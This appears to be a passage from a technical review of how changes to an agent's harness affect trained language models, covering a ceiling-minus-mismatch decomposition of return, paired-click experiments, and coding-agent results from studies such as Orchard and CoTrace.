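A change of harness can alter what an agent could achieve, how well its present weights do, or both. Mu and colleagues separate these effects by writing the agent's return as

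J = C − M

where C is the ceiling, the best return that any policy could get under the harness, and M is the mismatch, the return this model loses by making different decisions from the best policy. The argument runs as follows:

1. At each decision, the agent receives the task's reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, in this case the model before training. For action a in situation s, the penalty is τ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)), where π is the agent's policy, π_ref is the reference and τ sets the size of the penalty.
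2. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a and making the best decisions afterwards. The best policy, π\*, gives each action a probability proportional to π_ref(a|s) × e^(Q(s, a)/τ). If V(s) is the best return available from situation s, it follows that Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ log(π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)).
3. Suppose the agent makes one decision and the best policy makes all the later ones. The expected return is the average, over the agent's choices, of Q minus the penalty. Substituting for Q gives V(s) − τ × KL(π, π\*). Here KL is the average of log(π/π\*) over the agent's choices. It is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise.
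4. If the agent makes every decision, each one adds its own loss. M is the sum of these losses over the situations the agent actually reaches, with later losses discounted.

The ceiling C doesn't depend on the trained weights, so training under one harness can change only the mismatch M. A new harness can change both. Reversing the fields didn't change the ceiling but raised the mismatch from 0.015 to 0.484, so the whole loss of return came from the model's choices.

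A harness that offers more can therefore make a trained model do worse. In one experiment, the original harness allowed one click per decision, and the new one also offered every ordered pair of clicks as a single action. Paired clicks are a model-invoked mechanical advantage, a little like a looser action limit for AlphaStar. The researchers first tested the trained model in the new harness without changing its weights. They then continued training from the same weights, once in each harness, for the same number of updates.

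| Further training | Tested with | Ceiling | Mismatch | Return | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single clicks | 0.438 | 0.015 | 0.423 | 85.0% |
| None | Paired clicks | 0.450 | 0.137 | 0.313 | 72.9% |
| Single clicks | Single clicks | 0.438 | 0.015 | 0.423 | 83.4% |
| Single clicks | Paired clicks | 0.450 | 0.146 | 0.304 | 75.7% |
| Paired clicks | Single clicks | 0.438 | 0.051 | 0.386 | 78.3% |
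| Paired clicks | Paired clicks | 0.450 | 0.019 | 0.431 | 88.2% |

Paired clicks raised the ceiling by only 0.012 but raised the mismatch by 0.123, so the model did worse at first. An engineer who compared the two harnesses with fixed weights would have rejected the new one. But after further training, the model with paired clicks completed more tasks than either version with single clicks.

The identity shows when further training is worthwhile. The new combination beats the old one if its remaining mismatch is less than the gain in the ceiling plus the old combination's mismatch. Here that threshold is 0.012 + 0.015 = 0.027, and training reduced the new combination's mismatch from 0.137 to 0.019.

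Mu and colleagues tested the condition on nine harness changes that had lowered the model's return but could in principle improve on it. After training, all seven that raised the ceiling beat the original combination, and the two that lowered the ceiling did not. For eight of the changes, they had recorded predictions of the final gain, based on ceilings and mismatches measured beforehand. The predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of 0.95. The immediate change in return predicted the final gain poorly, with a correlation of 0.17.

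The ceiling includes the penalty for departing from the reference policy, so it doesn't measure only what a harness makes possible. One harness added only written instructions to the original, and its ceiling was 0.081 higher even though it offered no new actions. Better instructions bring the untrained model closer to good decisions, which reduces the penalty for making them. The instructions raised the ceiling over six times as much as paired clicks did.

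### Coding agents in unfamiliar harnesses

Coding agents have too many possible actions for anyone to compute the best policy. Mu and colleagues therefore used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-luna, as a stand-in for that policy when they tested Qwen3.5-9B in five coding harnesses. With its weights fixed, Qwen solved between 47.9% and 64.1% of 39 terminal tasks, depending on the harness. Subtracting the estimated mismatch from the estimated ceiling ranked the five harnesses correctly, but neither estimate did so alone.

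The estimates came from only three tasks, and the top two harnesses were almost tied, at 0.297 and 0.296. One estimate was negative even though the model solved nearly half the tasks in that harness, so the estimates are useful at most for ranking. They do suggest that a harness can cause trouble by increasing the number of calls. Qwen made nearly three times as many calls per task in DeepAgents, the lowest-ranked harness, as in Terminus-2, the highest-ranked. Its estimated mismatch per decision was similar in both, but more calls gave it more opportunities to go wrong.

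Harness changes can also break models trained specifically for software repair. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The paper's own model, Orchard-SWE, was trained on examples from two of the harnesses, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. None of the models was trained with the third, Kimi-CLI.

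| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Kimi-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 64.0% | Invalid tool calls | Invalid tool calls |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4% | 54.9% | 3.6% |
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1% | 64.3% | 45.0% |

Scale-SWE is an extreme case of interface dependence. In other harnesses, it wrote tool calls that they couldn't execute, so the test didn't measure whether it could still repair the software. OpenSWE-32B followed the required format but solved almost nothing in Kimi-CLI. The size of its initial drop is uncertain, because the 62.4% comes from the model's original paper, and *Orchard* lists it under the OpenHands harness in one place and SWE-Agent in another. The fall from 54.9% to 3.6% doesn't depend on that figure.

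These results show that a model can become dependent on a harness without reinforcement learning. The Orchard-SWE scores in the table match those of the version trained only to imitate recorded runs by stronger models. Later reinforcement learning used only mini-swe-agent and raised the model's score there from 64.3% to 67.5%. Peng and colleagues would need to test the final version in the other harnesses to find out whether this training made it more dependent on mini-swe-agent.

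In the same project, a new harness also helped without retraining. Orchard-Claw, a model trained for office tasks such as email and scheduling, solved 59.6% of tasks within three attempts, and 73.9% in a stronger harness called ZeroClaw. The share it solved on all three attempts also rose, from 31.7% to 41.0%, so the improvement didn't come only from more useful retries. In terms of Mu and colleagues' identity, any extra mismatch was smaller than the rise in the ceiling.

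### Matching one harness or training on several

Orchard-SWE's results suggest that training on more than one harness helps a model handle a change of harness. OpenHands supplied only 11% of its training examples, yet the model did nearly as well there as in mini-swe-agent. In the unfamiliar Kimi-CLI, it scored 19.3 points below its best, a large drop but much smaller than OpenSWE-32B's. Peng and colleagues credit the variety of their data, which included two teacher models and two sources of tasks as well as two harnesses. The three systems in the comparison also didn't all start from the same base model, and any of these differences could have contributed.

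Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3. According to Zhang and colleagues, it combined harness parts in many ways during reinforcement learning to keep the model from overfitting to one prompt or set of tools. They point out that this mixes harnesses without scheduling them. Their own fixed set of 33 prompts failed, which is a reason for caution but not strong evidence against Moonshot's method, since a longer training run could give the model far more practice with each harness.

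*CoTrace* (2026) takes the opposite approach and matches the training data to the one harness the model will use. It alternates between improving the harness and training Qwen3.5-9B. After each change, the system tests the agent on 102 terminal tasks and normally keeps the change only if the agent solves more tasks it previously failed than it fails tasks it previously solved.

The search for a better harness tries many candidates and rejects most of them. One version trained the model on successful runs from all the candidates, 149 to 308 per round. None of the resulting weight updates passed the test, so the whole improvement, from 77 to 86 solved tasks, came from changes to the harness. Another version used only 30 to 50 runs per round, all from the harness it had adopted. Its solved tasks rose from 78 to 88, and weight updates accounted for six of the ten additional tasks. A third version,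 which used reinforcement learning in the adopted harness, solved 90 tasks, and weight updates accounted for seven of the 12 additional tasks.

The final scores of the two imitation versions are too close to tell apart, since repeated tests vary by about two tasks, but the difference in what the weights contributed is larger. The method selects updates with the same 102 tasks it uses to report these gains, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. With a smaller 4-billion-parameter model, imitation in the matched harness added nothing through the weights, while reinforcement learning added 12 tasks.

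*CoTrace* reports that the trained models did better under the harness that had produced their training data but worse under mismatched ones. This is more evidence that models depend on their interface. A model matched this closely to its harness may need retraining when the harness is updated.

Training on runs from sibling harnesses helped in *Harness-S*, but that method used reward instead of imitation. In *CoTrace*, imitating a successful run could teach the model to expect help from a candidate harness that the system later rejected.

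### Is any of this resource dependence?

Most of these experiments change what the model reads or how it must reply. The paired-click experiment comes closest to testing resource dependence, because it includes two models with equal training, one with the resource and one without, each tested both ways. The model trained with paired clicks lost 9.9 points when it had to use single clicks. The other model gained 7.7 points from the same change. The resource dependence formula therefore gives

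D = 9.9 − (−7.7) = 17.6 points

Of these, 12.5 points come from the first model's higher score with paired clicks. The other 5.1 come from its lower score without them, which would support the worry that an easy advantage crowds out other skills. This model had also completed 85.0% of tasks with single clicks before its extra training, but it completed only 78.3% afterwards.

Even so, the need for a second click probably explains little of the loss. The tile task takes five clicks, and the checkbox tasks had fewer than five boxes, so the ten decisions allowed per task were enough even with single clicks. Removing paired clicks also changed the menu and the prompt. Reversing a few fields lowered a similar model's score by 66 points, so the change in presentation could easily account for a loss of five.

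A cleaner test would keep the paired-click menu and prompt unchanged but have the harness execute only the first click of each pair. The researchers could compare the two models under this change, then repeat the comparison with fewer decisions allowed so that the lost clicks mattered more. If the performance of the model trained with paired clicks then dropped more than the other's, the menu couldn't be the cause. They would still need to check that the other model understood the paired actions, perhaps by letting it practice with them briefly first.

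Zhang and colleagues could run a similar test with their existing parallel and serial search agents. They could give both agents 25 turns, keep each agent's own prompt, and have the harness run only the first query in each turn. If the parallel agent lost much more accuracy than the serial one, that would suggest that training with parallel search had made it worse at using one result to choose the next query. If it took longer but stayed as accurate, it would have kept its search skill.
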